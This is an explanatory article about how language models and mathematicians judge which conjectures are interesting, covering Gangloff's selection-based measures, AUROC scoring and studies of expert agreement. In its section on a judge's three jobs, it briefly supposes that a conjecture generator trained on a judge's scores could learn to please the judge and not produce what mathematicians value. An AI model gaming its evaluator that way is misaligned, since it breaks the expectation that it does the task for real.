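# Language models and mathematicians as judges of conjecture quality

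## Why generated conjectures need judges, and what is being judged

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone proposes as probably true without having a proof. A proof is a chain of logical steps that starts from axioms, the few assumptions mathematicians take for granted, or from results already derived from them, and ends in the statement. A conjecture becomes a theorem once someone proves it, and a single counterexample, a case in which the statement fails, disproves it. In 1946, for example, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had found a counterexample.

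Language models are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. This lets them answer questions, attempt proofs and write new conjectures on request. Their proofs may contain mistakes, so mathematicians often pair them with a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof step by step once someone has written it in an unambiguous formal language. The most important proof assistant here is Lean. Its main library, Mathlib, is a single collection of definitions and theorems by many contributors, and Lean has checked the proof of every theorem in it.

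It is easy to generate provable statements that nobody wants to read. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. They join every pair of ten true statements with the word "and", then repeat the process on the results. Ignoring small factors, ten statements become a hundred after one round, ten thousand after two, and a hundred million after three. In general, k statements become k^(2^j) after j rounds.

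Most of what language models write looks like mathematics that a person might have written, which makes it harder to sort the good from the bad. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. From that figure, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates, very roughly, a price of 100 to 1,000 dollars per result. It also counts 372 problems with a claimed result, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had put to the model. The effort needed to read the results has not fallen at the same rate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that by the end of October mathematicians at a meeting in London were complaining of papers that people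 could barely follow.

In October, at least, the model was working on problems it had been given. A problem that Erdős posed comes with his recommendation and decades of other people's failed attempts, but a conjecture newly invented by a program has neither, so a person or a program has to judge whether it is worth working on. Gangloff (2026) writes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that "as generation becomes cheap, selection becomes the bottleneck."

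### Five questions that a judge may confuse

A judge here is a mathematician or language model asked to rate a statement. A judge asked only whether a conjecture is "good" may be answering any of several questions, and two judges who disagree may have answered different ones.

Truth is whether the statement holds. A proof settles this for a theorem. A proof assistant can check the proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in words. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate and that nobody had yet confirmed this match. The worry has some basis. Hindustan Times reported that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had shown that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not correspond to the proof in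 the paper. Hansen still thought that the Lean code solved the problem. A conjecture has no proof to check, so a judge can only guess whether it is true.

A conjecture can deserve attention even if it is false. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed in August that the most famous problems solved by models had almost all been settled by counterexample. Mathematicians had spent decades on some of these false conjectures, with good reason.

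Difficulty is how much work or insight a proof takes, given what people already know. Novelty is whether anybody has stated the result before. Barkeshli and colleagues include difficulty in novelty by defining a new theorem as one that is not easily provable from current knowledge. Under their definition, a trivial remark that no book contains is not new, though it is new in the everyday sense and a literature search would confirm that.

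Usefulness is what a result lets people do. Mathematicians use theorems to prove other theorems, and Gangloff notes that scientists value them for what they help to model, compute or predict.

Interest, finally, is how much a statement deserves a mathematician's attention. Definitions of it tend to rely on one of the other properties. For Gangloff, a result in pure mathematics is interesting if it belongs in a minimal framework from which one can rebuild existing mathematics, which is close to usefulness. Collas (2026), following the mathematician William Thurston, puts human understanding first and denies that mathematics is a stock of results. The two accounts disagree about a result that shortens many arguments but has a proof nobody can follow. Both explain why being open and hard is not enough to make a question interesting. Erdős left thousands of questions, and Quanta Magazine singled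 out the one about unit distances as "both simple to explain and mathematically deep".

### Four hard cases

A statement of the millionth decimal digit of π fits on one line, while a proof that wrote out all the arithmetic would fill a great many pages. The statement is true and was once new, but the calculation is routine and this digit is no more interesting than the next. A judge who treats the length of a proof as a sign of depth will rate the statement far too high.

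Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes goes wrong in the opposite direction. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must all lie outside the list, and the list was therefore incomplete. That is the whole proof. The theorem is easy and more than two thousand years old, and it remains one of the most interesting facts about numbers. A judge who equates interest with difficulty would discard it. (A language model will almost certainly rate it highly, but the model has met it countless times in its training text, so the rating proves little.)

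A judge who looks for new facts will do even worse with reformulations. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced the notation a ≡ b (mod n), which means only that n divides a − b. The notation adds no new facts, since anything written with it can also be written without it, but it is very useful because congruences add and multiply like equations, which shortens proofs. For example, since 10 ≡ 1 (mod 9), every power of ten is also congruent to 1, so a number leaves the same remainder on division by nine as the sum of its digits does. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a discovery program could rank its proposals by how much they compress the whole web of proofs. Such a measure would reward Gauss's notation, though probably only once people had used it.

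Gangloff has evidence on this point from definitions, which likewise add no facts. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones. Gangloff tested how well various scores pick these out using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a main definition above one not marked as main, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counts of how much later results used a definition reached 0.677, while a language model's rating reached 0.549, barely above chance. The main judge in these experiments was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better, but the text of a new definition mostly doesn't show how useful it will turn out to be.

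The last case is a generalisation that is new but dull. Euclid's argument also shows that, for every finite list of primes and every whole number k ≥ 1, the k-th power of their product, plus one, has a prime factor outside the list. The case k = 1 is Euclid's own step. The general version is true, covers infinitely many more cases, and perhaps appears in no book. Nobody needs it, because the proof is word for word the same and the extra cases lead to no further results. A program that generates conjectures can produce such generalisations without limit, since almost any theorem has a parameter that one can loosen.

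Gangloff tested this kind of judgement directly. For 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote dull variants: generalisations, special cases, weaker versions and trivial rewordings. With the trivial ones removed, the model judge put the real result first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% expected by chance. It therefore preferred a dull variant more often than not. This is a poor result for a judge meant to sort a generator's output, because generators typically fail by producing statements much like these variants.

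### What a judge has that a formula lacks

One alternative to using judges is to compute a number. A popular measure divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, on the theory that a short statement with a long proof says a lot in few words. Anyone who applies it to the same text gets the same result, and it takes almost no compute. It also has some merit, since Gangloff found that in Mathlib the ratio alone reached an AUROC of 0.685 at identifying the theorems that contributors list as a file's main results.

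The ratio misjudges the cases above, putting the digit of π near the top and Euclid near the bottom. It also depends on which proof has been found. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that Anthropic had used its model Claude to cut a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. On that account, the ratio fell more than two-hundredfold while the theorem did not change. A conjecture has no proof to measure, so anyone who wants to sort conjectures before proving them has to work from the statement alone.

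People and language models can judge a bare statement using background knowledge that no formula over its text contains, such as what is famous, what a field has been trying to do, and what resembles a known dead end. However, a judge may give a different answer on another day or when the question is reworded, and nobody can inspect the procedure behind the answer. A score from a language model counts as a judgment only if someone asked the model for a verdict. A program can also calculate how improbable a text is under a model, and that number is a computed measure.

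### From Graffiti to the present

The first programs that made conjectures relied on handwritten rules. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, started from elementary ideas about sets and followed several hundred rules about what to examine next and what to count as interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with extremely few divisors, which are the primes. Lenat's later system EURISKO could also revise its own rules. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues built in the late 1990s, scored its concepts and conjectures against explicit criteria. In all three systems, the programmers chose what counted as interesting, at least initially.

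In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston developed Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. Most of its conjectures were inequalities between quantities computable for any graph. Graffiti tested each candidate on a stored collection of graphs and dropped those that failed, along with many that looked uninformative. Fajtlowicz then circulated the remaining conjectures among graph theorists. One conjecture was that, in a connected graph, the average distance between points never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by a line. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

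Fajtlowicz's arrangement let mathematicians judge conjectures by working on the ones that caught their attention and ignoring the rest, without having to rate them. This suited a program whose output a few dozen specialists could read, but each judgment took a lot of a mathematician's working time.

Judges now do three jobs. One is to filter a batch before a person sees any of it. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren’t Random Anymore* describes how the solution of a famous open problem went through an "AI grading pipeline" before any human looked at it. That pipeline graded a proof. Filtering conjectures is harder, because the judge must grade how interesting a conjecture is without a proof to check.

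Judges also rank conjectures, so that a reader with limited time knows where to start. People still do some of this ranking. According to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026), OpenAI's employees went through the model's results for the October release, picked those that seemed especially significant to them and grouped them into families. Other rankings come from models. Leech and colleagues point out that the claim that the release settled 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics relies on a top 500 chosen by AI systems. Anyone who repeats that figure as a measure of importance is relying on a model's judgment, probably without knowing it.

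Rankings also depend on the question that somebody started from. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a New Scientist report of December 2026, describes a proof about Boolean circuits, an abstract model of computation, that an OpenAI model wrote for one problem. After publication, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that it settled a harder one. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, a judge who rated the paper by its stated problem would have rated it too low.

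The judge's third job is to steer the generator, with its scores used either as a training signal or as advice on which problem to take up next. A filtering error loses a good conjecture and a ranking error delays one, but a steering error changes what the generator produces from then on. The generator may learn to produce conjectures that score well with the judge instead of ones that mathematicians would value.

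### Claims of "research taste"

Mathematicians were arguing about machine taste before the results of 2026. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, a post on a Columbia University site, announced a symposium on an essay by the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh about a program that teaches itself mathematics, with a talk by Timothy Gowers on whether mathematical interest is just a matter of taste. By autumn 2026, researchers were trying to measure "research taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. It reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computation of the best human experts to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). But the eight tasks came from AI research, and each gave the researcher a fixed problem, so the test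 doesn't measure the ability to pick problems, which is the part of the definition relevant to conjectures.

For mathematics the claim is harder to pin down. On 23 October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a mid-October essay. According to the essay, the leading laboratories were working to establish that their newest systems show preliminary signs of research taste. The essay predicted that OpenAI would argue this by letting an internal model called "Bel" run on one problem from a mathematician's research area, and that the model would find and exhaust all the related problems by itself. This is an outsider's forecast, and OpenAI made no claim about taste in its own statement of 6 October. If such a demonstration took place, it would show impressive reach and stamina. But the mathematician would still have chosen the first problem, and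 a system that works through every related problem never has to judge which of them matter.

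## What a judgement of interest can be checked against

A proof or a counterexample settles whether a conjecture is true, but nothing comparable settles whether it is interesting. In *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm could settle this. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its output has a given property, if some programs' output has the property and others' does not. Printing interesting theorems is such a property, since one program might print only Euclid's theorem on primes and another only empty truths like "if A then A".

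Rice's theorem rules out a program that correctly decides, for every possible generator, whether it prints interesting theorems, but a program might still judge single statements well. The theorem applies equally to the property of printing a theorem about circles, and people easily recognise a theorem about circles. The real obstacle is the lack of an agreed definition of interest for a program to apply. Quaresma and colleagues list eight measures from earlier work, from the number of symbols in a statement to its contribution to later proofs. They call these speculative because nobody had validated them, and propose surveying experts to find out what interest means in practice.

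Anyone testing a judge therefore needs a substitute for the right answer. They can ask people for ratings, look up what mathematicians have singled out in their own work, or wait to see what happens to a statement.

### Asking people

People can rate how interesting any statement is, including a conjecture that a program has just written. For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues collected such ratings from 63 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person thought about ten competition problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting each one was from 0 to 100 and gave a reason. The study used 18 problems: eight contest problems, a handwritten variant of each, and two controls. The researchers excluded anyone who rated one of the controls, "What is 28 + 13?", above 90.

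Giving a problem a rating of 80 doesn't commit the rater to working on it, and ratings of this kind depend on the question the researcher chose to ask. The samples are also small, and here the raters were not research mathematicians and the problems were not conjectures.

For each problem, the researchers averaged the human ratings and, separately, the model's repeated ratings, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of averages. The correlation, r, is 1 if the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one list that a straight line can predict from the other. If people's average ratings of four problems are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the model's are 62, 64, 66 and 68, the correlation is 1, although the model rates the problems about equally interesting. Averages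 also hide disagreement. A problem that everybody rates 50 has the same average as one that half the raters put at 0 and the other half at 100.

We should not expect a model to reach an R² of 1, because a different group of people would have produced somewhat different average ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured this variation with a split-half baseline. They repeatedly divided each problem's ratings at random into two groups and correlated the two groups' averages. The mean R² was 0.72 in their main text and 0.71 in their appendix, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87. With such a wide interval and so few problems and raters, a gap of a few hundredths between two models means little.

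The split-half R² of 0.72 is a little too low to be the ceiling for a model, though the paper treats it as one. Models are scored against the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than the average of half of them. If raters' errors are independent, a model that knew each problem's true average would reach an R² of about 0.92, and a new panel half the size of the original would reach about 0.78. A model that scores slightly above 0.72 has therefore done about as well as a small panel, and has not understood human taste better than people do.

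### Looking at what mathematicians chose

Gangloff studies the choices people have actually made instead of using questionnaires. An *evaluator* is anyone who selects results, whether a single author, the curators of a list, or the contributors to a library. Every result has a *profile*, a list of measured features such as the length of its statement, the number of its hypotheses, and the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. Gangloff converts each measurement into a percentile within the result's own subfield, so that a theorem does not rank higher just because all proofs in its area are long.

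Each evaluator's taste is represented by a weight for every feature, and the interest of a result to that evaluator is the weighted sum. Suppose theorem A is at the 90th percentile for proof length relative to statement length and at the 50th for the depth of the chain beneath it, while theorem B is at the 40th and 80th. An evaluator with weights 2 and 1 gives A a score of 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3 and B a score of 1.6, and so prefers A. An evaluator with the same facts about the theorems but weights 1 and 3 gives them 2.4 and 2.8, and so prefers B.

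We can't observe these scores, only whether the evaluator singled out a result. Gangloff connects the two by assuming monotone selection, which means that the more interesting an evaluator finds a result, the more likely the evaluator is to single it out. In symbols, P(selected) = F(score), where F is an increasing function. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate selected results from the rest. Each result gives only one yes or no, but results with similar profiles can be treated as repeated trials, much as one could estimate the bias of identical coins by tossing each coin once.

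This assumption allows Gangloff to treat a record of selections as evidence about interest. The data cannot confirm the assumption, because testing it would require scores that nobody can see. The weighted sum is a further simplification, and anything that mattered to the evaluator but is missing from the profile counts as noise.

Three of the recorded choices, which Gangloff calls labels, come from Mathlib, which supplies 237,115 handwritten theorems to the corpus. The 3,205 *marked* theorems are those that contributors put under a heading such as "Main results" in the summary at the start of a file. The 414 *listed* theorems are on four lists that people maintain alongside the library: a hundred famous theorems, a longer list drawn from Wikipedia, an overview of Mathlib by area, and an undergraduate curriculum. The 1,684 *named* theorems are those whose accompanying comment uses a name,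 such as "Fermat's little theorem". A program found the names by matching word patterns, so it also caught phrases like "Key technical lemma". Gangloff repeated the analysis on the 1,098 theorems named after a person and reached the same conclusions.

The fourth label, *stated*, comes from ordinary research papers. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 papers posted between 2010 and 2018 on arXiv, a public archive of preprints. A theorem, proposition or corollary is positive if the authors stated it in their introduction, and Gangloff compares it with the other results in the same paper.

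The Mathlib labels barely overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two sets share by the number in at least one of them. It is 0.03 for marked and listed theorems, 0.05 for marked and named, and 0.10 for listed and named. These values understate how much the selectors agree, because the sets differ so much in size. Even if contributors had marked every listed theorem, the index would be only 0.13. About 100 theorems are both marked and listed, whereas two unrelated selections of these sizes would share about six.

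The selectors' choices are related, but each selector leaves out most of what the others pick. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is dull, and a judge may have good reasons to rank an unlabelled theorem above a labelled one. A judge may also match one label well and another badly, so Gangloff reports the labels separately, though a single set of weights predicts all three nearly as well as separate sets do.

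### Scoring a judge with AUROC

Correlation works for comparing two sets of ratings. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a theorem was selected, Gangloff uses AUROC. This is the fraction of pairs of one selected and one unselected theorem in which the selected theorem scores higher, with a tie counting as half a correct pair. Suppose a judge gives scores of 7 and 4 to two selected theorems, and 6, 3 and 2 to three unselected ones. The 7 is higher than all three unselected scores, and the 4 is higher than two of them. The judge has therefore ordered five of the six pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

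AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare a model that gives only sevens and eights with a formula whose values run into the thousands. It also doesn't depend on how rare the marked items are, which is convenient for research but can mislead anyone who wants a shortlist. Marked theorems make up only 1.4% of Gangloff's corpus. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, a judge whose shortlist contains half of the marked theorems and a tenth of the others has an AUROC of about 0.82. That sounds good, but the shortlist would contain about 25,000 theorems, of which only 6% would be marked.

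A judge's score also depends on which theorems are compared. In Mathlib, Gangloff pairs theorems only within a subfield, so a judge can't gain from knowing which areas have more main results. Each arXiv pair comes from a single paper, so a main theorem is compared with other theorems and propositions that its authors also thought worth stating. This is a harder test, so the same AUROC reflects more skill on the arXiv pairs than on the Mathlib pairs.

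### Singled out for other reasons

People sometimes single out results for reasons other than interest. Gangloff notes that mathematicians cite, name and list a result by a famous author more often than an equally interesting one by someone less visible. A result is named after whoever found it first, and a later version that is cleaner or more general may stay obscure. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to state and prove in class. Many papers may cite a technical lemma because their proofs need it, although nobody finds it interesting.

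Whether a theorem's usefulness for teaching makes it interesting depends on the definition of interest. Quaresma and colleagues count a theorem's relation to what one is currently teaching as a local reason for finding it interesting, and its role in mathematics as a global one. The local reason is a distraction for someone deciding which conjectures deserve a researcher's attention.

Errors also occur in the other direction. An interesting result may go unnoticed in a paper that few people read, or as a lemma in a long proof. Sometimes its value becomes clear only after a later discovery.

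Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences names and citations, and convenience influences curricula, but neither affects what contributors write at the top of a Mathlib file. A pattern that appears in every label is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion. The features also include neither the author nor the date, so fame should mostly add noise, which makes the AUROC too low rather than too high.

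This argument is good for computed features but weaker for language models. Gangloff hides the names of theorems from the model judge, but a model may still recognise a famous statement such as Euclid's. If the curators and the model both favour famous results, their shared bias will look like agreement about what is interesting.

Gangloff does not count intellectual fashion as a distortion, because a fashion changes what mathematicians value before it changes what they select. This is consistent with the framework, which defines interest relative to an evaluator at a particular time. However, a judge fitted to these labels will reflect the tastes of the period in which people made the choices. The labels also don't include the reasons for a choice. Gangloff suggests that experts could rate matched pairs of results directly, which would help separate what they value from how they present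 their work.

### Waiting to see what happens

A judgement of interest can be checked against a later outcome, such as citation, which comes from people who had their own reasons to use the result. *Connected Theorems* (Bérczi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses citations to calculate influence scores for 1.88 million theorems in 102,000 papers from 180 journals. The method resembles PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. With the reported weights, 80% of a theorem's score comes from the theorems whose proofs cite it. Another 10% comes from the paper it appears in, and the rest depends on whether the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite it and on any conjecture it tries to resolve. A citation counts for a tenth as much if the two papers share an author, and a twentieth as much if it comes from the same paper.

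The researchers chose these weights themselves and had not yet tested how much the rankings change under different ones. The method also builds in some of the distortions that Gangloff wants to avoid. A fifth of a paper's score comes from its authors, whose own scores rise if they have spoken at the Congress, so a theorem gains from having a famous author. Papers in leading journals also get a bonus.

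The graph also includes 6,700 conjectures, but their scores are of limited use as labels of interest. A conjecture's score comes only from its links to other conjectures, mainly whether one implies the other. It doesn't depend on how many people cited the conjecture or tried to prove it.

Gangloff collected a more precise kind of citation, in which a later paper refers to a result by its number, such as "Theorem 3.2". This required guessing how each paper numbered its results. On held-out references, the guessed numbering pointed to a result of the right kind, such as a lemma or a theorem, 64% of the time, compared with 35% for a random result. In 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results, later authors had cited 8.5% of the results in this way. Whether the original authors had stated a result in their introduction predicted these citations with an AUROC of 0.588. The two measures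 are not independent, because many readers see only the introduction, so later citations partly reflect what the original authors chose to state there.

Outcomes also take years to appear, so they can't help filter today's conjectures. One can test a judge on old statements whose outcomes are known, but those outcomes may be in a language model's training data. A conjecture that nobody cites or works on may be dull, or people may not have noticed it.

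### Conjectures have few labels of their own

Most of these measures concern proved results, and much of the information in Gangloff's profiles comes from the proof, which a conjecture lacks. With all the features available when a theorem is first proved, the AUROC for marked theorems is 0.783. With features of the statement alone, it falls to 0.674. The loss is smaller for listed theorems (0.833 to 0.800) and named ones (0.830 to 0.793), whose statements are already fairly predictive. In the arXiv papers, statement features reach only 0.529, barely above chance, while proof features reach 0.626.

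Theorems are also a biased sample of past conjectures, because they are all true and somebody thought each one worth proving. A false conjecture can't appear among them, even if mathematicians worked on it for decades. Gangloff points out that people decide to share a conjecture based on examples, partial evidence and its connections to other results. The profiles of theorems contain little of this, so even a perfect fit to the labels might not carry over to conjectures.

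Large collections of open conjectures exist, but they provide little evidence of which conjectures are interesting. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. He looked for signs of attention from mathematicians and concluded that the data could not show this reliably. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the underlying sequence gives no links or references, and where there are some, they may concern the sequence rather than the conjecture. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set. An earlier team had chosen the conjectures by asking Gemini, Google's language model, for problems that were interesting but not famous, so the set already reflected a model's judgement of interest.

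*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes OpenConjecture, a weekly collection of conjectures from new arXiv papers. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, estimates how interesting each conjecture is. These estimates may be useful for sorting the collection, but testing model judges against them would be circular. GPT-5 Mini also labelled which conjectures were genuine and open. When GPT-5.4, a stronger model, checked 2,261 of the conjectures with that label, it rejected 337 (15%).

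The nearest equivalent to Gangloff's listed theorems is *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written in Lean. Some come from lists that mathematicians chose with care, such as Ben Green's open problems and the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of questions in group theory. Others come from broader sources, including Wikipedia, recent papers and the website MathOverflow. Green's list shows which unproved statements he chose, and we can check a judge of conjectures against such choices. But computing an AUROC also requires comparable conjectures that the same person considered and left out, and lists of open problems don't record those.

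## How far mathematicians agree, and what their reviews cost

A list of problems that one mathematician picked can serve as a standard only if other mathematicians would have picked similar problems. The largest body of evidence that they would, at least roughly, comes from Gangloff and consists of the choices mathematicians made in their own work.

### One taste for most of mathematics

Gangloff measured how well a common taste could replace the separate tastes of the selectors behind Mathlib's marked, listed and named theorems. The model fits one set of weights for all three groups, plus a correction for each group, and a penalty keeps each correction near zero unless the data support a larger one. On marked theorems, the common weights alone reach an AUROC of 0.758, and adding the contributors' own correction raises this to 0.783. Since chance is 0.5, the common weights achieve 0.258 of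 the 0.283 gain over chance, or 91%. The same calculation gives 99% for the lists and 98% for the names.

When Gangloff gave each Mathlib subfield its own feature weights, they predicted that subfield's selections slightly worse than the pooled weights did, by 0.010 to 0.026 in AUROC depending on the label. Across about thirty arXiv categories, the difference was 0.001. Separate weights are noisier because they have fewer theorems to learn from, and any differences in taste that the features captured were too small to make up for the noise. The features don't record symmetry, so the comparison would miss it if algebraists love symmetry and probabilists don't.

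Gangloff also tried the Mathlib weights on two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light, whose libraries other communities wrote. On Metamath's list of a hundred famous theorems, the Mathlib weights reached 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath's own library. The Mathlib weights were fitted using a list that includes the same hundred theorems, which makes this result less impressive. HOL Light's theorems named after a person are a better test, and there the Mathlib weights beat the library's own by 0.749 to 0.715, though there are only 55 such theorems. On Metamath results with other names, such as the commutative law, the Mathlib weights did worse than chance, at 0.416. People name elementary laws because they refer to them often, which has little to do with depth.

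Individual mathematicians have preferences of their own that persist from paper to paper, but these preferences are small. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific arXiv authors into two halves and estimated from each half how far the author's weights differ from everybody's. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the strength of the penalty. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the author's main category, and 0.01 for halves from two different authors. Knowing an author's preferences raised the AUROC for predicting what the author would put in the next introduction by only 0.008. Part of that gain may come from habits of presentation, since some people like to open with their most technical theorem.

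### Why this is agreement on average

The 91% to 99% are shares of only what the features can predict. Even with the contributors' own weights, the AUROC is 0.783, so the model puts more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of what the model treats as noise may be real disagreement about particular theorems. A group whose choices were almost unpredictable could still have a share of 100% if its own weights and the common ones both gave an AUROC of 0.53.

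Two curators can have the same taste and still choose mostly different theorems. Suppose they have identical weights and a hundred theorems tie for the highest score. Each curator has room for about ten and picks each theorem with probability one in ten, independently of the other. On average, their lists will have one theorem in common. Under Gangloff's method, they would correctly count as having the same taste. But their shared weights describe only the kind of theorem that gets chosen, which is not enough for someone who needs a verdict on a particular conjecture.

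The test with dull variants shows how much harder the single case is. After Gangloff removed features that leaked hindsight from the surrounding text of the file, the fitted weights ranked the real theorem above its variants in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. Even this small advantage mostly disappeared on types of variant absent from the training data.

The selectors' agreement also may not reflect a quality of the theorems themselves. They all had similar educations and learned the same landmark results, which is why Gangloff calls their agreement intersubjective. The people who review library files and maintain lists may be more conservative than the rest of the profession. The data include no applied mathematicians or scientists who use mathematics.

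### Asking mathematicians directly

Stated ratings show less agreement. In 1988 David Wells listed 24 theorems in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a magazine for mathematicians, and asked readers to score each one for beauty from 0 to 10. Fewer than a hundred replied, and he published the results in 1990. Euler's identity, e^(iπ) = −1, came first with an average of 7.7, and Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes averaged 7.5. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents chose themselves, most of the theorems were already famous, and beauty is not the same as interest.

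For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians each to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, although mathematicians often speak of them together. A judge who has to give a proof a single score must decide how to weigh these qualities, and two judges may weigh them differently.

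In a follow-up, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Aberdein showed the same proof to a group of mathematicians, whose answers differed widely on all four dimensions. Since everyone read the same proof, the differences came from the readers. Some of the variation presumably came from how they used the scale, because two people with the same opinion of a proof may rate it "fairly elegant" and "very elegant".

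In pairwise comparison, a judge says only which of two things is better, so judges don't need to share a rating scale. Rentuya Sa, Lara Alcock, Inglis and Fenner Tanswell used this method in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2023) with British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. They found agreement within and between the groups.

The two findings are compatible, for much the same reason as with the curators. If 65% of mathematicians prefer equation A to equation B, a poll of 200 will almost always put A first, and so will a second poll of 200 other people. But two mathematicians picked at random will agree only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A stable ranking from a crowd is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust any one member, which matters because a conjecture usually gets only one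 or two readers.

Pedro Quaresma and colleagues expected the meaning of "interesting" in geometry to vary between centuries, places and societies. They therefore planned to begin the expert survey they proposed in 2024 with two preliminary surveys on that question, and to run a third later about theorem-producing programs. In 2026, Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani published an analysis of a survey, which Gangloff cites as an example of direct expert ratings.

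### Two committees and the same papers

Reviewing research papers is closer to judging conjectures, because the reviewers are assessing new work and their decisions have consequences. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how much these decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014 its organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 43 of them (26%). In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 submissions. Both committees accepted 99, both rejected 580, and they disagreed on the other 203 (23%).

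Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%, of the papers, compared with the 23% on which they actually disagreed. Careful reading by several experts thus removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. The result looked worse to authors, because 203 of the committees' 401 acceptances went to papers that the other committee had rejected.

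Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later tracked what happened to the submissions. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Among the accepted papers, review scores did not correlate with later citations.

In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time, even though they knew those papers as well as anyone. This suggests that haste and ignorance don't fully explain why people disagree about a paper's quality.

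How much of this carries over to mathematics is uncertain. Conference reviewers get several papers at once, often from outside their speciality, and have a few weeks to review them. The editor of a mathematics journal usually looks for one or two specialists and gives them months. Two referees who check a proof carefully should also mostly agree on whether it is correct, because that question has a definite answer. But good journals reject plenty of correct papers for not being important enough, and mathematicians have no more to go on than computer scientists when they judge importance. Many editors ask an expert for a quick opinion on importance before anybody checks the proof, which is about as close as ordinary practice comes to judging a conjecture without a proof.

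To measure how far mathematicians agree, a journal would have to send the same paper to two sets of referees without telling either. Ordinary submissions don't provide this comparison, because the profession forbids submitting a paper to two journals at once. If the pattern from NeurIPS holds in mathematics, experts will reject worthless conjectures more reliably than they pick out the best ones, and a conjecture that one specialist finds dull may deserve a second reader.

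### The price of a specialist

Mathematicians referee papers slowly and without pay. At many journals the median time from submission to acceptance runs from about half a year to well over a year, and the paper spends much of that time waiting for someone to get to it. Hard cases take longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, that relied on extensive computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it twelve referees. After about four years the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but couldn't certify all of it.

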